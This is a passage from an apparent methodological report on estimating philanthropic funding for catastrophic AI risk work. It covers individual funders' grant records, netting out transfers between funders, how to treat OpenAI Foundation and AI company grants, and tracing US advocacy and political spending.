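Tallinn was the only donor in the 2025 round, but some other rounds had more than one. In the second half of 2023, the Future of Life Institute also donated, and its column adds up to $1,548,000. The announcement also includes $1 million that Tallinn gave to a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on his own initiative, before the evaluators finished. The evaluators recommended $223,000 for the group.

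Dustin Moskovitz accounts for $29 million of the main round in 2026. That leaves about $34 million for Tallinn, almost the same as the fund recommended that he give in 2025, so nearly all the growth in the main round would then come from Moskovitz. His foundation also supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, so the larger round is weaker evidence that the donor base is broadening than it appears.

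The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants list has a 2026 entry for a mathematics conference that gives the amount as "$4,000 and $26,000", presumably from Tallinn and Moskovitz in that order. A program that reads only the first number would record $4,000 instead of $30,000, and the same error in other 2026 entries could leave out much of Moskovitz's contribution.

The fund expects to announce its three theme rounds by the end of November 2026. These rounds are mainly for other causes, so most of their $6–12 million will not count as AI risk spending, even under a broad definition.

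### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund made grants itself, so its records don't have the same gap between recommendations and grants. Its payout reports listed the grants from a period and explained the reasons for some of them, and the EA Funds database lists every published grant with its amount. The reports are more useful for deciding whether a grant counts as catastrophic AI risk work, but a year's total is easier to add up from the database. Some entries list the recipient as anonymous, so an estimator can count the money but can't match the recipient against another funder's list.

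The Long-Term Future Fund's grants are unusually small. McAleese found that its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, compared with $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. The fund's roughly 820 grants since 2017 total just under $35 million, less than Coefficient Giving's single grant to Redwood Research in November 2025. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 137 hours.

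A fixed share is therefore a reasonable shortcut. The fund gave $6.67 million in 2023, and McAleese estimated that about two thirds of it was for AI safety, though his figure of $4.3 million is closer to 64%. His figures imply a share of 74% for 2024, but only half of the roughly $20 million he says the fund has spent since 2017. The share seems to have risen, so applying a recent share to the early years would overstate AI spending in those years. For 2023 the choice matters little, since shares of 50% and 74% give $3.3 million and $4.9 million.

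| Year | All grants | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $6.67 million | About $4.3 million |
| 2024 | $5.4 million | About $4 million |
| 2025 | $1.2 million | About $0.8–0.9 million, if the share was 64–74% |
| 2026 | About $4 million expected, including the successor fund | Probably most of it |

Subtracting the figures for 2023 to 2025 from the lifetime total leaves about $22 million for 2017 to 2022 and the fund's last months in 2026. This is close to McAleese's $20 million if his figure stops before 2023. If it includes 2023, about $8 million of the lifetime total is missing from the yearly figures.

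The fund's plans were an unreliable guide to its spending. It intended to give $8.4 million in 2024, but McAleese's count of that year's grants is 36% lower. Some of the gap may be grants that were recorded after he updated his figures in January 2025.

The $1.2 million for 2025 is the least reliable figure in the series. It comes from Manifund's bulletin, which also reports that the fund was in transition and had published no recent payout report. The 78% fall from 2024 could mean that the fund was winding down, that some grants had not yet been entered in the database, or both. An estimator should label the figure provisional but needn't spend long on it, because even if the fund gave as much as it did in 2024, the AI total for 2025 would rise by only about $3 million, or 0.5% of the sum of Manifund's figures for all funders.

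For 2026, the fund and its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, belong in one row because Manifund's $4 million covers both. The fund's earlier AI share of grants shouldn't carry over, because the successor expects to make few grants on other topics.

Adding the two funds' totals would count some money twice, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants to the Long-Term Future Fund. In the second half of 2023 alone, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants recommended about $762,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund, equal to 11% of what the latter fund gave away that year.

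## Adding smaller funders without counting money twice

Excluding Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund's rows for 2025 add up to about $121 million, a fifth of the total. Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation, accounts for $10 million of that. The rest comes from Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) and Manifund itself. Of these four, only Manifund, with about $6 million, publishes every grant. Leaving out the other three would omit $105 million, most of which is probably real. But accepting their totals risks double counting, because these funders give money to one another and advise some of the same donors.

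### How far to trust each figure

The table starts with the funders whose giving is easiest to check. Most of the amounts come from the 1 November 2026 edition of Manifund's bulletin.

| Funder | What outsiders can see | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund | Every grant | $5.9 million | $7.05 million by 1 November |
| Future of Life Institute | A list of eight grants | $7.08 million | Nothing yet |
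| BlueDot Impact | Running totals and an incomplete list | Under $10,000 | About $9.1 million by 1 November |
| Longview Philanthropy | Yearly totals | Over $60 million for AI | A withdrawn target of $200 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | One rounded total | About $30 million, all causes | Up to $100 million, all causes |
| AISTOF | Some grants, plus Manifund's estimates | About $15 million | $25–40 million |
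| Lightcone Commons | A forecast | $0 | About $45 million |
| Founders Pledge | No total for AI | Unknown | Unknown |
| Individual donors | Scattered mentions | Unknown | Unknown |

Manifund's records are the easiest to use because they show how much of a project's money came from regrantors. For example, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, raised $238,000 on Manifund, including $135,000 from four regrantors.

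The Future of Life Institute has no row in Manifund's table, so an estimator has to add its grants separately. The two largest on its 2025 list, published in July 2026, were $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and $1.95 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The institute also gave $1 million to HITRECORD, a media company. An estimator should find out what that grant funded before counting it.

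BlueDot Impact started making grants at scale only in 2026. By 1 November it reported 1,181 small "rapid grants" worth $3.5 million and 95 career transition grants worth $5.65 million. Its browsable list had 851 entries, worth $2.09 million, so an estimate based on the list would miss most of the money. Some of the grants are for biosecurity, and BlueDot gives no total for a newer programme of seed grants.

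Longview Philanthropy has published three totals for 2025. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, which seems to date from the end of that year, reports over $50 million. Later statements report over $60 million for AI and over $75 million for all causes. These totals are all minimums, so they don't contradict each other, but the $75 million figure also includes Longview's work on nuclear and biological threats.

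Outsiders can trace only about a fifth of the $60 million. Longview Philanthropy's private Frontier AI Fund paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025, according to a June 2026 copy of the fund's web page. Longview's public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund, received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025 and made six grants. Longview sends its private funds' reports only to donors, which allows it to support confidential projects. By August 2026, Longview had removed the dollar figures from the Frontier AI Fund's page, so it's worth saving a dated copy of any page that an estimate relies on.

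Longview's figures for 2026 are much weaker. Manifund originally forecast $350 million by doubling the half-year rise in the total on Longview's website, assuming that the starting total of $89 million was complete at the end of 2025. It probably wasn't, because Longview directed over $75 million in 2025 and perhaps almost $30 million to AI in 2024, which add up to more than $100 million. If Longview added $10 million of older grants to the website in early 2026, the forecast would be $20 million too high. The $200 million figure that replaced the forecast was only a target, and a later job advert said simply that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025.

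The $30 million figure for Macroscopic comes from one sentence in *Macroscopic Ventures*, a topic page on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. The page doesn't divide the money by cause. Macroscopic's past grantees include a New York University programme on the minds of animals and AI systems, and the scope rule puts AI welfare on a separate line. The narrow figure is therefore below $30 million, but nobody outside Macroscopic can say by how much. Macroscopic also invested in early funding rounds of the AI company Anthropic, and an estimator should leave those investments out.

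The figures for AISTOF are hard to reconcile. The fund says it has raised over $30 million, while Trace estimates that it has given $47 million to date. Either the fundraising figure is out of date or the estimate is too high. Trace itemises about $4.2 million in grants, close to the $4.5 million that AISTOF gave through its Manifund account in 2025 and 2026, so very little of its giving through other channels seems to be visible. Manifund's forecast of $40 million for 2026 relies on private communications.

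Lightcone Commons expects to grant about $45 million in its first round, but the eight funders described in its launch post offered only about $24 million in total. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others gave as much, and Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million. The Long-Term Future Fund and its spin-off, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, offered about $2 million each. The source of the other $21 million isn't public, and Lightcone Commons had published no results by 1 November. One recipient, the prediction market site Manifold Markets, has announced a grant of $275,000. An estimator would need to check that grant against the scope rule.

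Founders Pledge, whose members promise to give away part of what they make from selling their companies, has no row in Manifund's table. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 results list it beside a recommendation of $1,083,000, but only as the charity receiving the money on behalf of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. That figure doesn't measure what Founders Pledge's members give to AI safety.

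Individual donors are the hardest to count, since those who leave a public record are mostly the ones who give through a fund or announce their gifts. Large general foundations are also easy to miss because AI is a tiny part of what they do. For example, the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world. The 2025 amount is 1% of Macroscopic's total.

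### The netting procedure

Netting takes three steps:

1. List every funder in the estimate.
2. Mark each grant that went to another funder on the list.
3. Count either first-hand donors or final grants. Counting first-hand donors means adding up what people and foundations gave from their own money, and ignoring what intermediaries then did with it. Counting final grants means adding up what reached the organisations doing the work, and ignoring gifts to intermediaries.

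Double counting happens when an estimator mixes the two methods, for example by counting both a foundation's gift to a fund and the grants the fund made with that money.

For final grants, let *G* be all the grants that the listed funders paid in a year, and *T* the part of *G* that they paid to one another:

Net total = *G* − *T*

In a hypothetical example, a foundation grants $100 million, including $10 million to Fund A. Fund A also receives $4 million from an individual and grants $12 million, including $1 million to Fund B. Fund B receives another $2 million from the public and grants $2.5 million.

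| Funder | Grants paid (*G*) | Paid to other listed funders (*T*) | Final grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million |
| Fund A | $12 million | $1 million | $11 million |
| Fund B | $2.5 million | $0 | $2.5 million |
| **Sum** | **$114.5 million** | **$11 million** | **$103.5 million** |

Counting first-hand donors gives $100 million + $4 million + $2 million = $106 million. The $2.5 million difference is money that the two funds received but did not grant that year. They may have kept it for later or spent it on staff.

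This difference can be large. The Frontier AI Fund raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid out $11.1 million, so a count of original donations would be $8.9 million higher than a count of final grants. Final grants are usually the better measure because they are closer to what is spent on actual work and because intermediaries publish more than their donors do. A count of final grants also includes money that donors gave years earlier, such as the cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021.

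### Which transfers to subtract

McAleese's 2023 figures for the three main funders add up to $80.3 million. If that includes Open Philanthropy's $3.1 million for the Long-Term Future Fund and the roughly $0.76 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, the net total is 80.3 − 3.1 − 0.76 = $76.4 million. The Long-Term Future Fund's $4.3 million covers only AI grants, so the total needs no further adjustment for the third or so of its money that the fund spent on other causes.

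Other transfers need more thought:

| Transfer | Amount | Whether to subtract it |
|---|---|---|
| AISTOF through Manifund, 2025 | $1.75 million | Yes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund to Manifund, 2024 | $90,000 | Only what Manifund regranted |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund to Longview, 2024 | $522,000 | Only what Longview regranted |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, 2024 | $530,000 | Only if that fund has its own row |
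| Open Philanthropy to Longview, October 2024 | About $16 million | No, because it paid operating costs |
| Open Philanthropy to a National Science Foundation programme | $5 million | No, but leave out the programme's awards |
| Coefficient Giving to BlueDot Impact, 2025 | $25.6 million over three years | No, but reduce BlueDot's 2026 figure |

AISTOF's $1.75 million is 30% of what Manifund reports for 2025.

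The Survival and Flourishing Fund made its three 2024 recommendations for general support, which can pay for staff as well as grants. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund has announced no grants on its website, so it will probably have no row, and subtracting its $530,000 would then remove the money from the estimate altogether. For Longview and Manifund, the right amount to subtract is between $0 and $612,000, which is too little to justify much research.

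Open Philanthropy's support for Longview matters far more. *Longview Philanthropy General Support October 2024* describes a grant of $15.2 million for operating costs, while a list of Open Philanthropy's grants gives $15.96 million, perhaps after an increase. This grant doesn't overlap with Longview's own total, which covers the grants it directs. Longview also works on nuclear and biological risks, so only a share of its operating costs belongs in an AI total. The list shows ten grants to Longview worth $22.3 million, and only one, $500,000 for nuclear security, mentions grantmaking in its title. McAleese left Longview out partly because much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, but these grants suggest there was little double counting to avoid.

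Matching funders by name can also cause mistakes. A program that checked the receiving charities in the 2024 results against the list of funders would find Founders Pledge and wrongly subtract its $1,083,000, almost as much as the other three recommendations combined.

Philanthropic money in the National Science Foundation programme is easier to count by donor than by award. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the programme's $20 million, so about a quarter of an average award is private money. Counting the $5 million once under Open Philanthropy and omitting the awards gives the same philanthropic total as splitting each award.

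Coefficient Giving's $25.6 million to BlueDot counts towards 2025, when BlueDot made almost no grants. BlueDot's 2026 grants draw partly on that money, so adding the two years together counts some dollars twice, even though neither year contains a duplicate on its own. BlueDot's chief executive says it has raised $71 million in total. If its grants draw evenly on all of that, 36% of the $9.1 million, or about $3.3 million, was already in Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure. The true overlap could be higher, since other counted funders may have supplied part of the rest, and Coefficient Giving made another grant in September to support the career transition programme.

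Pooled funds often don't publish what each donor gave. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of over $10 million from four AI companies and several philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn. An estimator who adds the fund to those two donors' total giving will count some of their money twice, but can't tell how much.

Recipients' announcements can help avoid double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five main sources for the safety research group's 2025 commitments, including the AI Safety Fund, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Money from Schmidt Sciences and from Tallinn may each have reached FAR.AI by two routes. This doesn't affect a count of final grants, because FAR.AI secured over $30 million in total whichever routes the money took.

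### When an adviser and a donor report the same grant

Netting works when money passes from one funder to another. It doesn't work for "money directed", meaning grants that an adviser recommended but someone else paid. The adviser never held that money, so there is no transfer to subtract.

According to *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*, by Longview Philanthropy, major donors can pay into Longview's funds or make their own grants to organisations it recommends. Longview's *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)* includes both in the money Longview directs. Suppose a donor's foundation pays $2 million to a research group after talking to both Longview and Coefficient Giving. Both advisers could reasonably say they directed the $2 million, and the foundation's tax return would show it too. An estimator who added all three figures would get $6 million.

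Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 AI safety donors and offers to connect donors with Longview and AISTOF, so those funds can later grant and report money that donors gave on its advice. It usually advises donors on their own giving instead of pooling their money, partly because policy groups benefit from having donors who fit their political or national setting. Outside donors can also support groups that Good Ventures won't fund. Those grants are unlikely to duplicate Good Ventures' own, but they could easily appear in both an adviser's total and the donor's records.

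A gift and the matching gift it prompts should both be counted, because they are separate money. For example, some organisations want only a minority of their money to come from Good Ventures, so a dollar from someone else can lead to roughly another dollar from Good Ventures. But if an adviser's total includes money that other funders gave later, an estimator should leave that part out. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations in AI safety and related fields, reports $500 million in follow-on funding for the ones it has backed. Adding that to Manifund's sum would nearly double that total.

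The simplest rule is to assign each grant to whoever paid it and to record money that a funder directed but didn't pay in a separate column. Trace helps find duplicates because Manifund draws its records from both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Tallinn's own donations. Longview doesn't publish enough detail to assign each grant to its payer, so the best option is to use its total and leave out separate entries for donors it may have advised.

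### How much this could inflate a 2025 total

Coefficient Giving invites people who give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch, so multiplying the number of donors it advises by $250,000 gives a low estimate of their giving. Twenty donors would give $5 million a year, less than 1% of Manifund's $566 million. The real amount is probably higher, since some donors must give more than the minimum.

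Donors other than Good Ventures supplied about a fifth of Coefficient Giving's total across all causes in 2025. Applying that share to the $351 million it reports for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding gives $70 million as a high estimate of the overlap. Most of that money could be counted again in Manifund's table only under Longview or AISTOF, whose rows total $75 million. Even if all $70 million were counted twice, the overlap would be about 12% of the sum.

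That is very unlikely. Coefficient Giving says Longview and AISTOF advise donors independently of it, and the Frontier AI Fund raised only $20 million in nine months. If half of that money and half of AISTOF's $15 million came from donors Coefficient Giving had also counted, the overlap would be about $18 million, or 3%. The overlap could be close to zero, because Manifund takes its figure for Coefficient Giving from the public grant lists, and the old grants database generally omitted outside donors' money.

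Adding a row for individual donors makes the risk much greater. Longview Philanthropy says it offers advice to anyone giving more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, so most donors large enough to appear in public records also give enough to have an adviser. At worst, the row could repeat all of Longview's $60 million and the $70 million from Coefficient Giving's other donors, adding $130 million, or 23%, to the sum. It should therefore include only gifts that neither adviser is likely to have counted, such as small donations made directly to research groups.

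## Handling AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation and other new institutional funders

Some of the newest money comes from AI companies or charities connected to them, and an estimator has to decide whether to count it as philanthropy. The decision hardly changes the totals for 2024 and 2025. It matters much more for 2026, when Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million, about 14% of the sum of Manifund's figures for all funders.

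### A test for each source

Three questions settle most cases:

1. Did the funder give the money away? Grants and donations pass. Salaries for the funder's own staff, fees for services and investments fail.
2. Who controls the money? If an AI company decides where it goes, or an organisation that controls an AI company does, the money is industry-linked and needs its own line.
3. Is the purpose within scope? The scope rule is the same as for any other funder.

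An Anthropic employee who sells shares and donates the proceeds is an ordinary donor under this test, because the company has no say in the gift.

### The OpenAI Foundation's structure and grants

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. After it set up a for-profit business in 2019, the nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million to $3.3 million, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) explains that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business and holds shares in it that OpenAI then valued at about $130 billion.

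Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the reorganisation, says the agreements that allowed it require the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. That duty doesn't cover the foundation's choice of grants, so the grants are still industry-linked.

In 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit made 22 grants worth $7.6 million, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc*, a summary of its tax data. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) identifies two for AI safety: $1 million to a safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley. Together they make up about a quarter of the money granted that year.

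Manifund's figure of $0 for the OpenAI Foundation in 2025 looks right or nearly right. The foundation awarded about $41 million that year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave $40.5 million of that to 208 community organisations (the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*), which leaves at most about $1 million for everything else.

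In March 2026 the foundation announced that it would invest at least $1 billion "over the next year" (Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). The period therefore runs into 2027, and the money covers life sciences, jobs, community programmes and AI resilience. The larger announcements so far are:

| Programme | Amount | Catastrophic AI risk work? |
|---|---|---|
| AI resilience | Over $130 million | Partly |
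| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | No |
| Public data for health research | Over $125 million | No |
| First life sciences grants | $100 million | No |
| Community organisations | $59.5 million | No |
| City services, with the Rockefeller Foundation | $50 million | No |
| **Sum** | **About $715 million** | |

The AI resilience and first life sciences figures come from Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, and the health data figure comes from Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026). The jobs figure, from The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников*, includes projects the foundation will run itself. The community figure combines a $9.5 million second wave from the first fund with the $50 million in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The Rockefeller Foundation may be paying part of the $50 million for cities.

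By December the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a second-hand Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The announcements in the table leave about $285 million of the commitments unexplained, or more if some of the jobs money still awaits approval. Manifund's figure of $250 million would be correct if $120 million of the unexplained money were for AI resilience. This is plausible, but some of the unexplained money could be for smaller programmes the foundation has also announced, such as weather forecasting for farmers.

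Manifund also treats the first $130 million as grants already made, whereas Zaremba wrote that the foundation was "working to finalize" them.

### What "AI resilience" includes

Zaremba divides the programme into four areas, and the scope rule gives a different answer for each:

- AI model safety covers independent evaluations, ways to verify that companies deploy models safely, and alignment research. Nearly all of this belongs in a narrow total.
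- Cyber-resilience aims to protect important organisations that can't afford strong defences, and to prepare for security problems that more advanced AI will bring. Only part of this meets the narrow rule for information security.
- Bio-resilience favours defences that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and cleaner indoor air. Most of this belongs only in a wide total.
- Research on how AI affects young people falls outside both totals.

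Zaremba doesn't say how much each area will get. The table shows what would count if each got a quarter, which is purely an assumption:

| What the estimator counts | If the programme gives $130 million | If it gives $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| Model safety | $32.5 million | $62.5 million |
| Model safety and half of cyber-resilience | $48.8 million | $93.8 million |
| Model safety, cyber-resilience and bio-resilience | $97.5 million | $187.5 million |
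| All four areas | $130 million | $250 million |

The highest figure is almost eight times the lowest. Until the foundation publishes its grants, the second row is a reasonable placeholder for a narrow total and the third row for a wide one. Manifund's $250 million fits neither total because it appears to cover the whole programme.

The label's scope also varies. Taylor's list in March had no cybersecurity area, and Zaremba describes the jobs programme as part of the "broader AI resilience agenda" even though the foundation runs it separately. Taking that phrase literally would add another $250 million, none of it for catastrophic risk.

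### Grants from AI companies

Company grant programmes are much smaller, and it is often easier to find the announcement than proof of payment:

| Programme | Announced | Amount | Evidence of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | 25 October 2023 | Over $10 million, including philanthropists' money | FAR.AI names it as a funder; OpenAI's nonprofit probably paid it $1 million in 2024 |
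| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | 14 December 2023 | $10 million | $950,000 to Berkeley in 2024 |
| OpenAI's gift to The Alignment Project | 19 February 2026 | $7.5 million | Announcement only |

The $1 million is the grant to the Meridian Institute. An estimate that includes the AI Safety Fund's grants should subtract this $1 million from OpenAI's row to avoid counting it twice.

The Superalignment programme offered grants to academics, nonprofits and individual researchers for work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Its full $10 million can't have gone through OpenAI's nonprofit in 2024 and 2025, because the nonprofit gave at most $6.6 million in 2024 apart from the Meridian grant, and at most about $1 million in 2025 outside its community fund. The company may have paid the rest directly or not at all. An estimator should count the grants that recipients confirm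 and mention the announced $10 million only in a note.

The Alignment Project is a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. OpenAI's money brought the fund's total to more than £27 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. As with the National Science Foundation programme, the simplest method is to count the private gift once and omit the fund's awards.

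Anthropic has committed $200 million with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. An estimator shouldn't count either commitment without evidence that some of the money is for preventing catastrophes.

Paid evaluations are harder to classify. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Any fee for that work would fail the test because it would buy OpenAI a service. Access to unreleased models is valuable to the assessors, but it isn't a donation of money. If a foundation's grant covers an assessor's salaries, the foundation's row already includes it.

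### Schmidt Sciences and other large foundations

Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, easily passes the first two parts of the test because it gives money away and no AI company controls it, although Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Manifund's figure of $10 million for Schmidt Sciences in 2025 covers 27 AI safety grants, averaging about $370,000 each. Its figure of $20 million for 2026 is a guess.

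The $10 million is the announced size of a programme, so payments may appear in tax returns for other years. The foundation's wider AI portfolio also includes work that makes AI more capable, which an estimator should exclude. Its safety grants mostly support academic research, so anyone estimating a narrow total should read each grant's stated purpose. There are only 27 grants, so this would take about half a day.

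Other large foundations are putting money into AI, but much of it goes to problems other than catastrophic risk. Humanity AI (2026), for example, has opened a $10 million call for community projects on education, work and culture. Counting such programmes because they mention AI governance would overstate spending on catastrophic risk.

### Companies' own safety teams

Most estimates of philanthropy leave out companies' safety teams because the money spent on them isn't donated. A company pays its researchers to work on its own products and can move them to other projects at any time. Safety work is also hard to separate from ordinary product development. For instance, training a model to follow instructions reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell.

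Early estimators included these teams anyway. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* assumed $300,000 per company researcher, which covered salary, overheads and computing. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, and that OpenAI and Google Brain had 0.5–1.5. At $300,000 each, that comes to $1–2 million a year. Spending during 2016 was probably lower, since most of DeepMind's researchers arrived at the end of the year.

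McAleese later multiplied team size by salary and roughly doubled the result for overheads:

| Company | Safety staff | Median salary | Cost per person | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |

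This is the source of his figure of $32 million a year (range $19–54 million). As a simple check, the midpoints of the staff ranges give 60 people and $30.5 million.

The weakest step is doubling wages to estimate total expenses. McAleese based the multiplier on two nonprofits, MIRI and Redwood Research, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages, respectively. With 60 people, those multipliers give about $27 million and $55 million. He thought his estimate was probably too low because AI companies spend much more on computing than nonprofits do.

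Current team sizes are largely guesswork because companies don't routinely report them. McAleese's table dates from when Anthropic had 164 employees and OpenAI had 1,268, so scaling up his total would be unreliable. Hypothetically, 500 safety staff at $1 million each would cost $500 million a year, nearly as much as all the philanthropy in Manifund's figures for 2025. Adding such a large and uncertain number to a count of grants would obscure most of what a donor could learn from the grant records.

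### Whether industry-linked grants should count

The case for counting industry-linked grants is that they pay for real safety work. A Berkeley researcher can do the same experiment with OpenAI's money as with Coefficient Giving's, and a donor who ignores the OpenAI money will think the field is more neglected than it is. A company can also give up control over who gets its money. OpenAI, for example, says its gift to The Alignment Project does not influence how the fund selects projects.

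The case against is that the funder has an interest in the results. An AI company may prefer research that improves its products, or avoid funding work that could support stricter regulation. The company can also limit what outsiders see. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that OpenAI's new assessors have narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

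Industry-linked money may also disappear when the field needs it. TNW argues that a fall in AI share prices would cut the budget for scrutinising AI companies just as the need for scrutiny grew. Donations from AI companies' employees carry the same risk, so reporting company grants on a separate line doesn't remove it from the main total.

These objections are good reasons to label the money, but poor reasons to leave it out, because, as with the disputed benchmark grants, they don't change what the money paid for. The tally should therefore show industry-linked grants on a separate line below the main philanthropic total, so that readers can include them or not:

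| Type of money | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences' safety grants | Main total |
| Personal gifts from AI company employees | Main total |
| OpenAI Foundation's grants within scope | Industry-linked line |
| AI companies' grants to outside researchers | Industry-linked line |
| AI Safety Fund | Industry-linked line, with a note that philanthropists supplied part of it |
| Companies' own safety teams | A note, outside both totals |
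| Fees for evaluations | Leave out |

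## Finding advocacy and political spending

Some of the money for reducing catastrophic AI risk pays for lobbying, public campaigns and election advertising, little of which appears in grant databases. In the United States, what outsiders can see depends mainly on the spending organisation's legal form.

### What each legal form has to disclose

A charity, or 501(c)(3) organisation, can do some lobbying but can't support or oppose candidates. It can opt for a fixed limit of 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity with a $1.5 million budget could spend up to $225,000 on lobbying.

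According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, a 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without these limits and can also spend money on elections if this isn't its primary activity. That usually means elections must account for less than half of its spending.

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates. Its advertising for or against candidates counts as "independent expenditure", and it reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). An ordinary PAC can give candidates limited amounts. Anthropic's own committee, AnthroPAC, is an ordinary PAC, and employees can each give it up to $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)).

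| Who reports | What the public can see | When | Are donors named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Income, spending and lobbying, on Form 990 | Yearly, up to about 11 months after the financial year ends | No, except for private foundations |
| 501(c)(4) organisation | The same, plus election spending | The same, but within days for large election ads | Generally no |
| Super PAC or ordinary PAC | Donations, transfers and election spending | Quarterly or monthly, but within 24 or 48 hours for large independent expenditures | Yes, above $200 |
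| Any group with federal lobbyists | Approximate spending on federal lobbying | Quarterly | No |

Because of these deadlines, a super PAC's spending often becomes public before its donors' names do. Shortly before a quarterly deadline in 2026, three super PACs linked to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organisation that campaigns for AI safeguards, had disclosed $3.48 million of election spending. At that point, Transformer could find only one contribution from Public First Action in the super PACs' filings, for $50,000.

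### Why grant databases miss this money

Private foundations and donor-advised funds can't pay for election campaigns, so campaign spending doesn't appear in most grant databases. Foreign nationals can't fund US campaigns either, even indirectly, which rules out some of the field's European donors. Most of the money has to come from Americans giving in their own names or from organisations that don't have to identify their donors.

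Other funders also pay for some advocacy that a foundation could legally fund. Coefficient Giving's example is conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. These groups' other funders may not publish their grants.

Transformer's *Anthropic*, a page of its campaign finance tracker, shows how much individuals can give directly. It lists $5.29 million from the company's employees:

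| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Public First, a super PAC linked to Public First Action | $3.15 million |
| Dream NYC | $0.79 million |
| Candidates' own campaigns | $0.78 million |
| AnthroPAC | $0.36 million |
| Public First's two sister committees | $0.21 million |

These gifts total more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave for AI safety in 2024, but none of them would appear in a foundation's grants list.

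### A search procedure

1. List every legal entity connected to a group, including its charity, its 501(c)(4) organisation and its committees. Names vary between filings. The super PACs' records have separate entries for "Public First Action" and "Public First Action, Inc", and a search for one would miss millions of dollars from the other.
2. Look up each committee on the FEC's website by its identification number. Download its receipts, its transfers and its independent expenditures for the whole election cycle, which lasts two calendar years.
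3. Search individual contributions by donor and employer. One Anthropic employee's gifts to Dream NYC appear as $550,000 under one order of the donor's names and $240,000 under the other. Filers also sometimes give the wrong employer.
4. Search the federal lobbying database for the group's quarterly reports. A group that employs lobbyists includes what it pays outside lobbying firms in its own total, and those firms report the same money as income, so an estimator should use only one of the two. State lobbying needs a separate search, which matters because several AI laws come from states.
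5. Get the Form 990 for each charity and 501(c)(4) organisation. It shows the year's total spending and any grants to related groups.
6. Compare the results with the grant databases and subtract transfers.

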